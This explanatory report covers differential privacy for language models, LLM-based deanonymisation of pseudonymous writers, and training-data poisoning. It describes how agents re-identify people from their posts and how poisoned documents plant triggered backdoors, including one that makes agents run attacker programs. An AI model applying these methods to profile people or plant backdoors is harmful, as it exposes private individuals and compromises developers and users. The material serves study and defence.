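The δ term allows for rare outcomes that break the ε limit. NIST's guidance on differential privacy is Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). An earlier draft (Near and Darais, 2023) describes a deliberately bad procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's data in full. This procedure satisfies the definition of differential privacy if δ is greater than 1/n, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records for any procedure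 that can fail this way.

The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability of landing in S when the record was in the data is the attacker's true-positive rate, and the probability when it was not is the false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack can detect at most 7.4% of members when ε = 2, because e^ε is about 7.39. When ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a limit far above 100%. Applying the definition in the other direction gives a slightly tighter limit, but it is still not useful.

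| ε | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate (δ negligible) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Even ε = 2 lets an attacker's odds that a record was in the data rise by a factor of up to 7.39. An attacker who began with even odds could become 88% sure, while one who began with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could reach only about 0.7%. With ε = 8, the attacker who began at 1 in 1,000 could reach 75%. These are worst cases that assume the attacker knows every other record in the data set, and real attacks may be much less successful.

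Once private training is finished, nobody can weaken the guarantee by downloading the model's weights or querying it any number of times, because neither uses the training data again. Refusals and output filters, by contrast, can fail under repeated attempts.

### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, and the gradient describes the direction and size of that adjustment. DP-SGD alters the procedure as follows:

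1. The program draws a random batch, in which every example has the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example instead of one for the whole batch.
3. It clips the gradients. If the limit on length is 1 and an example's gradient has length 5, the program multiplies that gradient by 0.2. It leaves a gradient of length 0.4 alone.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and then adds random Gaussian noise (noise that follows the bell curve) to the total for every weight.
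5. It divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
6. It adds the step to a running account of the privacy loss and stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

Clipping limits how much an unusual record can change the model, and the noise hides the remaining effect. The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the ε of every step, so ten steps at 0.1 would give a total of at most 1. Over many thousands of steps, this sum greatly overstates the loss, so developers use tighter calculations.

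Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of text in each batch. The standard deviation of the noise was about 0.61 times the clipping limit. This is less than the largest effect a single sequence could have on a step, so the noise in one step would poorly hide a sequence from someone who knew it was in the batch. Most of the protection comes from drawing the batches at random. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch.

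The enormous batches improve accuracy. The program adds the same amount of noise whether a batch holds a hundred sequences or half a million, but the patterns that sequences share add up, so they stand out from the noise when the batch is large enough. A model with more weights also takes in more noise, since every weight gets some. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

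### What VaultGemma achieved

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of the model's training data and found no outputs that matched the original text exactly or came within 10% of it. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount.

This protection made the model much less capable. The table shows three of the benchmark results from the *VaultGemma* report, as percentages. Gemma 3 1B is Google's ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

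| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier, which is generous for its HellaSwag result. But privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is a newer design and VaultGemma was trained on Gemma 2's data.

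Google called VaultGemma the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and it may still be. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), from November, still used it as the example of a privately pre-trained model. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion weights. The VaultGemma team warns that private fine-tuning leaves the original training data unprotected and can give a false sense of security. That objection matters less for the insurer, because the letters it has to protect are used only in fine-tuning.

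### Why protecting a sequence does not protect a person

VaultGemma's guarantee compares training with and without one sequence, or perhaps 800 words of text. Someone whose phone number appears in only one sequence gets the full protection. If it appears in two, removing the person means changing both sequences. Each change can multiply the probabilities by up to e², so together they allow a factor of e⁴, equivalent to ε = 4. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raises the cap on detection from 7.4% to 54.6%. With three sequences, ε is effectively 6 and the cap is too high to be useful.

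Information about a person who isn't famous can also appear in several training sequences. Google sampled some documents up to seven times when it assembled the training data, and it counts each copy as a separate unit. A page that appeared once on the web could end up in seven sequences, which would raise the effective ε to 14. Google also split long documents into several sequences. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma will generally be able to supply a fact that many sequences contain. They add that protection at the level of each user would be better where a developer can tell which data belongs to which user.

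Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on repeated text of this kind. Google had sampled its test passages evenly, so most had probably occurred only once. Diwan and colleagues instead used about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on similar data. With five attempts per passage, the rates were 9.8% and 13.6%. The researchers could not check whether these passages were in VaultGemma's training data or how often they appeared there.

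They also gave the model 200 prompts such as "Email address of Mark is". Two answers contained details that they confirmed belonged to real people, though they acknowledge that this is not good evidence of memorisation. None of these findings breaks the formal guarantee, which never covered repeated text. But they do mean that "no detectable memorisation" applies only to the kind of passage Google tested, and a buyer could easily read more into the claim.

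The insurer knows which customer sent each letter, so it could define a record as all the letters from one customer. A common way to do this is to limit how many letters it keeps from each customer, for example to five. The training program must then add more noise for the same ε, because one customer can influence the result through up to five letters.

Even this would not protect everyone in the letters. A claimant may describe a spouse's illness or another driver's injuries, and the same spouse may appear in a relative's claim. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) tested user-level protection on the emails of 148 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The researchers used only messages in the employees' sent folders, because received and forwarded messages have several authors. This links each email to one author, but the people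 discussed in the emails still have no guarantee of their own.

### Judging a guarantee with NIST's guidance

NIST wrote SP 800-226 for organisations that have to evaluate claims like Google's. It published the final version in March 2025 and says the changes from the 2023 draft make the language more precise. In the draft, Near and Darais compare a privacy guarantee to a pyramid, with ε and the protected unit at the top. Below them are the correctness of the software, the security of the system, and how the organisation collects its data. Weakness at a lower level, such as an unprotected claims database, undermines everything above it.

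The draft considers an ε of 1 or less a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values up to 20, and experiments have shown that values near the top of that range sometimes, but not always, protect people in practice. The draft treats the protected unit as in many ways more important than ε, and recommends the individual user as the default. It advises against comparing values of ε if the units differ. A supplier offering ε = 2 per sequence may therefore give its customers less protection than one offering ε = 4 per person.

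By these standards, VaultGemma's ε is moderate and its unit is weak. Its δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is slightly more than one divided by its 12.7 billion sequences, which is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. That would be alarming in a procedure that might publish a whole record, but Gaussian noise does not fail that way, and Near and Darais regard the exact δ as less critical for methods that rule out such failures. Google did well on disclosure. It published ε, δ, the unit, the noise level and the batch size, and it disclosed that it had not built the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, with differential privacy. It also used an existing software library instead of writing its own, as NIST recommends.

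NIST's draft also acknowledges that its approach doesn't work well for text. When one person's email describes another person, it is unclear whose privacy is at stake, and it may be impossible to define a meaningful unit of privacy. NIST hoped that standards and certification would follow, so that people who don't understand the mathematics could rely on a privacy claim.

### Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting

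Private training can cause a model to make more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. They then used software to measure the share of its claims that the real articles supported. On AI topics that the model could not have seen before, the share was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The ε = 8 model had apparently learned nothing from the new articles, and it made wrong statements instead of leaving out what it didn't know. The drop from ordinary fine-tuning to ε = 16 was not statistically significant, but human readers also found more unsupported claims at that setting. VaultGemma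 was also less factual than the ordinary Gemma models.

These results weaken the case for a large ε as a compromise between privacy and accuracy. At an ε of 8 or 16, the formal limit on membership inference is almost useless, and the model still loses accuracy. Such training may reduce leaks in practice, but the developer would have to show this by attacking the model, as with any other defence.

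The added noise reduces accuracy more for small groups, so the AI RMF's warning about sparse data applies here. Near and Darais give an example from one US census district. With ε = 1, the noise could reduce the recorded number of American Indian residents to zero, but it would hardly change the count for the largest groups. Customers with a rare disease would be in the same position in the insurer's data. They need protection most because they are the easiest to single out, but a private model would learn the least about their claims.

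A defender of private training can answer that a model should not learn facts found in only one person's file. If the insurer wants to know how long water damage claims usually take, thousands of letters contain the answer, and the noise added during training should do little harm. The guarantee would also give a European developer stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks when it has to document that its model is anonymous. Sinha and McKenna expect further research to narrow the gap in ability between privately trained models and others.

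The objection is stronger for general-purpose assistants. Few companies would accept a model as weak as VaultGemma to block an attack that, in the experiments of Hayes and colleagues, worked only modestly on models that had seen each document once. The case for private training is better when the records are sensitive, the data set is large and the task is simple. Near and Darais say that current methods work best with simple models and very large training sets, so they would suit a fraud detector trained on millions of claims much better than a chatbot fine-tuned on a few thousand letters.

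The insurer might do better not to train the chatbot on the letters. It could leave them in a database and have the software retrieve a letter only for staff who are entitled to read it. That keeps the letters out of the weights without reducing accuracy, although the insurer must then secure the database and everything that passes through the prompt.

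## Identifying anonymous people from what they write online

Keeping a person's data out of a model's training set doesn't stop an attacker from putting that person's public posts in a prompt and using the model to identify them. Someone who posts under a pseudonym may mention a city in one comment, a profession in another and a child's age in a third. Each detail fits thousands of people, but the combination may fit only one. NIST calls the underlying risk "enhanced data aggregation capability" in Appendix B of the AI RMF.

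### Guessing age, place and income from posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) measured how well language models infer personal facts from ordinary comments. In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 deduced that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 public profiles on Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of forums, and labelled eight of the writers' attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess agreed with their label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses agreed 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2% and age at 78.3%. The researchers had used search engines and could see which forum each comment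 came from, while GPT-4 had only the text. They estimate that the model worked 240 times faster than they did, at a hundredth of the cost.

These percentages measure how often the model agreed with human readers, who could not confirm most of the facts. A mistake shared by the model and the readers counted as a success. The researchers also chose forums likely to contain personal details and dropped labels they were unsure of, so the rate for randomly chosen Reddit users would probably be lower.

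A chatbot can also draw out details that a person has not posted. Staab and colleagues simulated conversations between two instances of GPT-4. One played a friendly companion with secret instructions to find out the user's age, sex and location, and the other played the user, with instructions not to reveal them. The companion guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

### Linking an account to a person

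To re-identify an anonymous writer, someone who has inferred the writer's age and city must still match that profile to a known person. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed tables of ratings and dates, which most online writing does not provide.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the posts instead of relying on the tables. The model first extracts clues from each account, such as a profession, a region or an unusual hobby. Software then makes a short list of candidates whose clues have a similar meaning. A more capable model compares the account with the people on the list and picks the most likely match, or none. The system then ranks its matches by confidence so that the attacker can discard the doubtful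 ones.

To test such a system, researchers need to know the right answers, which they don't have for people who have stayed anonymous. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. In two further tests, they split each Reddit user's posts into two profiles and tried to match them. One test separated posts in a general film forum from posts in specialist ones, and the other separated older posts from newer ones, with a year's gap in between.

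### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of people with a true match whom the attacker identifies correctly. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct. Suppose an attacker investigates 10,000 accounts that all have a true match. With 54% recall and 90% precision, the attacker identifies 5,400 people correctly and names the wrong person 600 times. An attacker who guesses only when more confident might reach 99% precision with 45% recall, identifying 4,500 people correctly and naming the wrong person about 45 times.

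These are roughly the results of the LinkedIn test. The table gives recall at 99% precision for all three tests, with an adaptation of the Netflix method for comparison.

| Test | Candidates | Language models | Netflix method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

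The 45.1% is approximate, since the paper's analysis of different pool sizes gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision. The film result is low because the system used only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for those users but 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both sets. People become easier to identify as they write more, even if no single post is revealing.

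People who link their accounts publicly are probably less careful than people who want to stay hidden, so Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured may be too high for real targets. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply. Even if it does, precision would fall, because the attacker would make fewer correct guesses and the same number of wrong ones.

### Why a larger pool produces more false matches

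Suppose a simpler program compares an anonymous account with each candidate separately. It recognises the right person half the time, and it declares a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons with the wrong person. The table shows what happens when an attacker runs it on 1,000 accounts.

| Candidates | Correct matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
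| 1,000,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |

The program is equally accurate in every row, but each additional candidate gives it another chance to be wrong. To keep 98% precision with 100,000 candidates, it would need an error rate of one in 10 million. An attacker can instead demand more confidence before accepting a match, which lowers recall. In the LinkedIn test at 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extended this trend to estimate recall of 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but the largest pool they tested had 89,000.

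Precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a match in the pool at all:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)U)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Among those accounts, T is the share the attacker identifies correctly (recall), and F is the share for which the attacker picks the wrong person. U is the share of accounts without a match for which the attacker names anyone. If T is 50% and both F and U are 1%, precision is 98% when every account has a match but only 33% when one in 100 does.

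Lermen and colleagues report at least 9% recall at 90% precision even when only one account in 10,000 has a match. By the formula, this result requires U, the false-match rate for accounts without a match, to be about one in a million or less. They tested only about 5,000 such accounts, which is too few to establish a rate that low even if none were falsely matched.

### Agents that search the open web

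An attacker without a list of candidates can give an AI agent a description of the account and access to a search engine. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 Hacker News users after removing direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were correct, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. It did worse with Reddit users who had discussed their careers in general terms, identifying nine of 36.

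The researchers also tested the agent on people who really were anonymous, using partly redacted interviews published by Anthropic in which scientists described how they use AI. Of 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names to be right but could not confirm them, because Anthropic had not released the identities. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews in the collection, which also covered other professions, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. The lower rate is unsurprising, since a scientist who describes a published project gives the agent something to search for. To get firmer answers, *AgentDoxx* added 822 synthetic interviews modelled on people whose identities are known.

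Attackers no longer need much expertise either. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), agents running GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 reproduced the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 users. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their matching rules by hand, but the agents had only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates.

### How well the defences work

Protecting the training data, even with differential privacy, does not prevent these attacks, because the clues come from the prompt and the web. Staab and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had memorised the Reddit comments in their study and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Lermen and colleagues suspect that their models had trained on Hacker News and Reddit, but the models identified more people when they reasoned for longer, which memory alone would not explain.

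Deleting names and other identifiers, a method NIST suggests in section 3.6 of the AI RMF, helps only partly. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove every place, organisation, date, age and number it could detect. GPT-4 still guessed the writer's location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool worked best on facts people had stated outright, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the facts human readers had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%. Such a tool can recognise "Melbourne" as a place but can miss indirect clues such as "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with the city.

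Rewriting the whole text can remove subtler clues. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) has an agent explain how it identified an author, then uses the explanation to guide the rewriting. The new version kept most of the original meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) also tells the rewriting model which details identified a person, and tests the result against three models with web search. A rewrite that protects against these agents may still fail against a better one. Differentially private rewriting offers a provable limit on privacy loss, but *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) notes that it requires balancing privacy and usefulness. For example, an interview about someone's research is of little use if the rewrite makes the research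 unrecognisable.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. They did not measure how well any of these measures work. Their own Reddit data came from archives already circulating on a file-sharing service, and limits on Reddit's servers cannot affect those copies. Rate limits would also do little to stop someone who needs only the posts from a single account to identify its owner.

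Model refusals have stopped few attempts. In Staab and colleagues' tests, the models of two companies refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so the subject may have triggered them rather than the attempt to profile someone. Companies have changed their models since 2023, but *Stylometry-Assisted* found that models still typically rejected only overt requests, such as an instruction to deanonymise an article's author. In the interview test, Lermen and colleagues' agent gave no name for 22 of the 33 scientists, but they do not separate refusals from failures to find a convincing match. They doubt that companies can reliably block such attacks, because each step resembles ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

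### Whether skilled investigators could always do this

Private detectives, journalists and police have long identified people from scattered clues, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise. A sceptic could argue that AI therefore creates no new exposure, and that anyone who needed real anonymity should already have been more careful.

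Most people have relied on being too unimportant to investigate. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) compared agents with professional investigators on intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. The agents matched the professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures as $16 for the agents and nearly $300 for the professionals. The agents also wrote full dossiers for about $100 each. Volunteers rated their own dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the time a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours. One agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and number. Another dossier revealed an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships.

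The saving would change a great deal for a government that wants files on 10,000 critics, though it may change little for one determined stalker with $300 to spend. At the volunteers' estimate, the government would need about 150 investigators working for a year (300,000 hours), while agents would do the work for about $1 million. False matches also grow with the number of targets, and a government may not check each one before acting on it.

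Courts have treated the effort of gathering information as a form of protection. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, although the notice itself was public. US law has a similar idea called "practical obscurity". Much has therefore changed for people whom nobody would have paid to investigate, even though the sceptic is right about what investigators could do.

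The AI RMF offers limited protection against this, because it is voluntary and a stalker will not follow it. It is more useful to organisations that hold other people's writing. NIST counts people who never interact with an AI system among those it can affect, which would include the insurer's claimants if the insurer deleted the names from their letters and shared them with outside researchers. Before sharing the letters, the insurer could have an agent try to identify a sample of the claimants, then check the results against the names it already has. This would measure the agent's recall and precision on the insurer's own letters while the insurer could still decide to keep them private.

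## Planting documents in training data: the 250-document experiment

Data poisoning changes how a model behaves, whereas the attacks described so far take information out of an AI system or use the system to learn about people. The amount of planted data an attacker needs depends on their goal.

To make a model worse at everything, an attacker has to corrupt a noticeable share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched models with and without corrupted text and compared how well they predicted clean text. The damage was roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and the length of training. Adding clean text lowers ε and therefore the damage.

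An attacker may instead want a model to give wrong answers to particular inputs. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of a data set of about 400 million. The model trained on the altered data misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. False statements about one subject can work in a similar way. Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training data set, and even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

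The 250-document experiment was about backdoors. A backdoor affects a model's behavior only when the input contains the attacker's trigger, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it.

### What the researchers did

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that a poisoner controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which few attackers could plant. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random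 positions in the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, making 72 models.

The researchers chose a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Anthropic explains that researchers can measure gibberish as soon as a model has learned to predict text, whereas a backdoor that inserts flaws into computer code shows up reliably only after further training. Gibberish could still be a nuisance. If the hypothetical insurer's model had this backdoor, a claimant could stop the assistant from summarising a letter by putting the trigger in it.

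The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean probability of the tokens. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens are as hard to predict, on average, as a random choice among 50 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

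The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size. The last column below gives approximate values from Anthropic's charts.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity by the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
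| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which about one in 619,000 was poisoned. That share was more than 20 times smaller than in the smallest model, yet the attack was no weaker.

### Why the count mattered more than the share

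Each poisoned document trains the model to expect random tokens after the trigger. No particular token becomes likely, so the model learns to spread its probability over many of them and produces gibberish after the trigger. Ordinary documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct what the model writes after it. This is probably why adding clean text barely weakened the attack. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, which may make up for the extra clean text they see between poisoned documents.

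Model size and the amount of training data increase together in the table, so the table alone cannot separate their effects. The runs with half and double the data make this possible. In those runs, the model with 600 million weights began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had already been trained on.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same training batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text to learn the behaviour.

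In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included some examples that taught it to comply if the request contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. If the insurer pays contractors to write example conversations for its assistant, a large data set would not protect it from one dishonest contractor.

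It is less certain that 250 documents would be enough for the models people use today. VaultGemma is small by current standards, but it was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### Whether an outsider could get the documents in

Souly and colleagues themselves added the poisoned documents to the training data. An outsider would have to get them past whoever collects and filters the text, and Anthropic argues that this has always been the harder part of an attack. On this view, learning that 250 documents are enough helps defenders more than attackers.

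Carlini and colleagues had already described two ways an attacker could plant content in training data. The first uses expired domain names. Many image data sets are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the images. Some of the websites have since closed, and anyone can buy their domain names and put up different images. In 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large data sets this way for $60. The researchers bought some of the domains, without serving any harmful content, and recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of this attack in two data sets and found none. The second way is to edit Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an edit made just before an article is copied can remain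 in the version that developers use.

These routes reach only certain sources. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text an attacker could get into general web data through public comment sections. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, so no live site was affected, and ran the pages through an openly published filtering process. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

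0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who chose pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues say automated posting could do this, although sites may block it and AI companies may filter more strictly. Even 250 inserted comments might not have the same effect as the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

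### Whether a backdoor survives later training

To turn a model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive this training. In the English-to-German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

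Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token data set, trained models with up to 4 billion weights on it, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that users' requests already contained, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The agents performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so an organisation that tested only such tasks would have missed the backdoor.

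These percentages are high partly because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted one bad command as a success. An agent that ran the command in 8% of attempts would score about 93% by this measure. The strong result also took far more than 250 documents. In a single run with the rare trigger, the researchers cut the poisoned share by a factor of 200, to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, and success fell from 20% to 1.4%. This implies that the original share was about half a million documents. Training a model to take a harmful action may therefore require many more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish. Because all the models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for this kind of backdoor.

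Researchers have found conflicting effects of model size. The success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as models grew. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one brand over another, without a trigger, and found that fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion weights, and a general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a trigger that never appears in the clean examples.

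A company can also inherit a backdoor by building on someone else's model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning by the new developer reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning did not reliably reduce it further. The insurer should therefore not count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a model it has licensed.

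### Scanning a finished model

Memorisation can help defenders. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so a scanner can extract some of them with techniques that recover other training text. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the extracted text and checks whether they change the model's behaviour as triggers typically do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the work as a basis for checking models with published weights.

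*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would still raise no false alarms about a quarter of the time. The method also depends on the model producing the trigger when writing freely. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase, and only one of 512 samples was related to it.

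In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and tested several ways of finding the triggers. The best method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they set off the unwanted behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a real defender might never think of the right phrase. None of the methods reliably exposed every backdoor.

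### What the joint government guidance would catch

The most detailed official advice on poisoning is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It came out in May 2025, five months before the 250-document study. The agencies recommend using NIST's AI RMF for regular risk assessments and add specific safeguards for data.

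One defense is to publish a cryptographic hash of every file in a data set. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. This would stop the expired-domain attack, because the replaced image would no longer match its hash. Six of the data sets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted such checks, although three newer ones came out without them. Hashes would not stop the 250 documents if they were already poisoned when the developer first collected them. The agencies acknowledge this limit for data crawled from the web, which has no trusted original to compare against.

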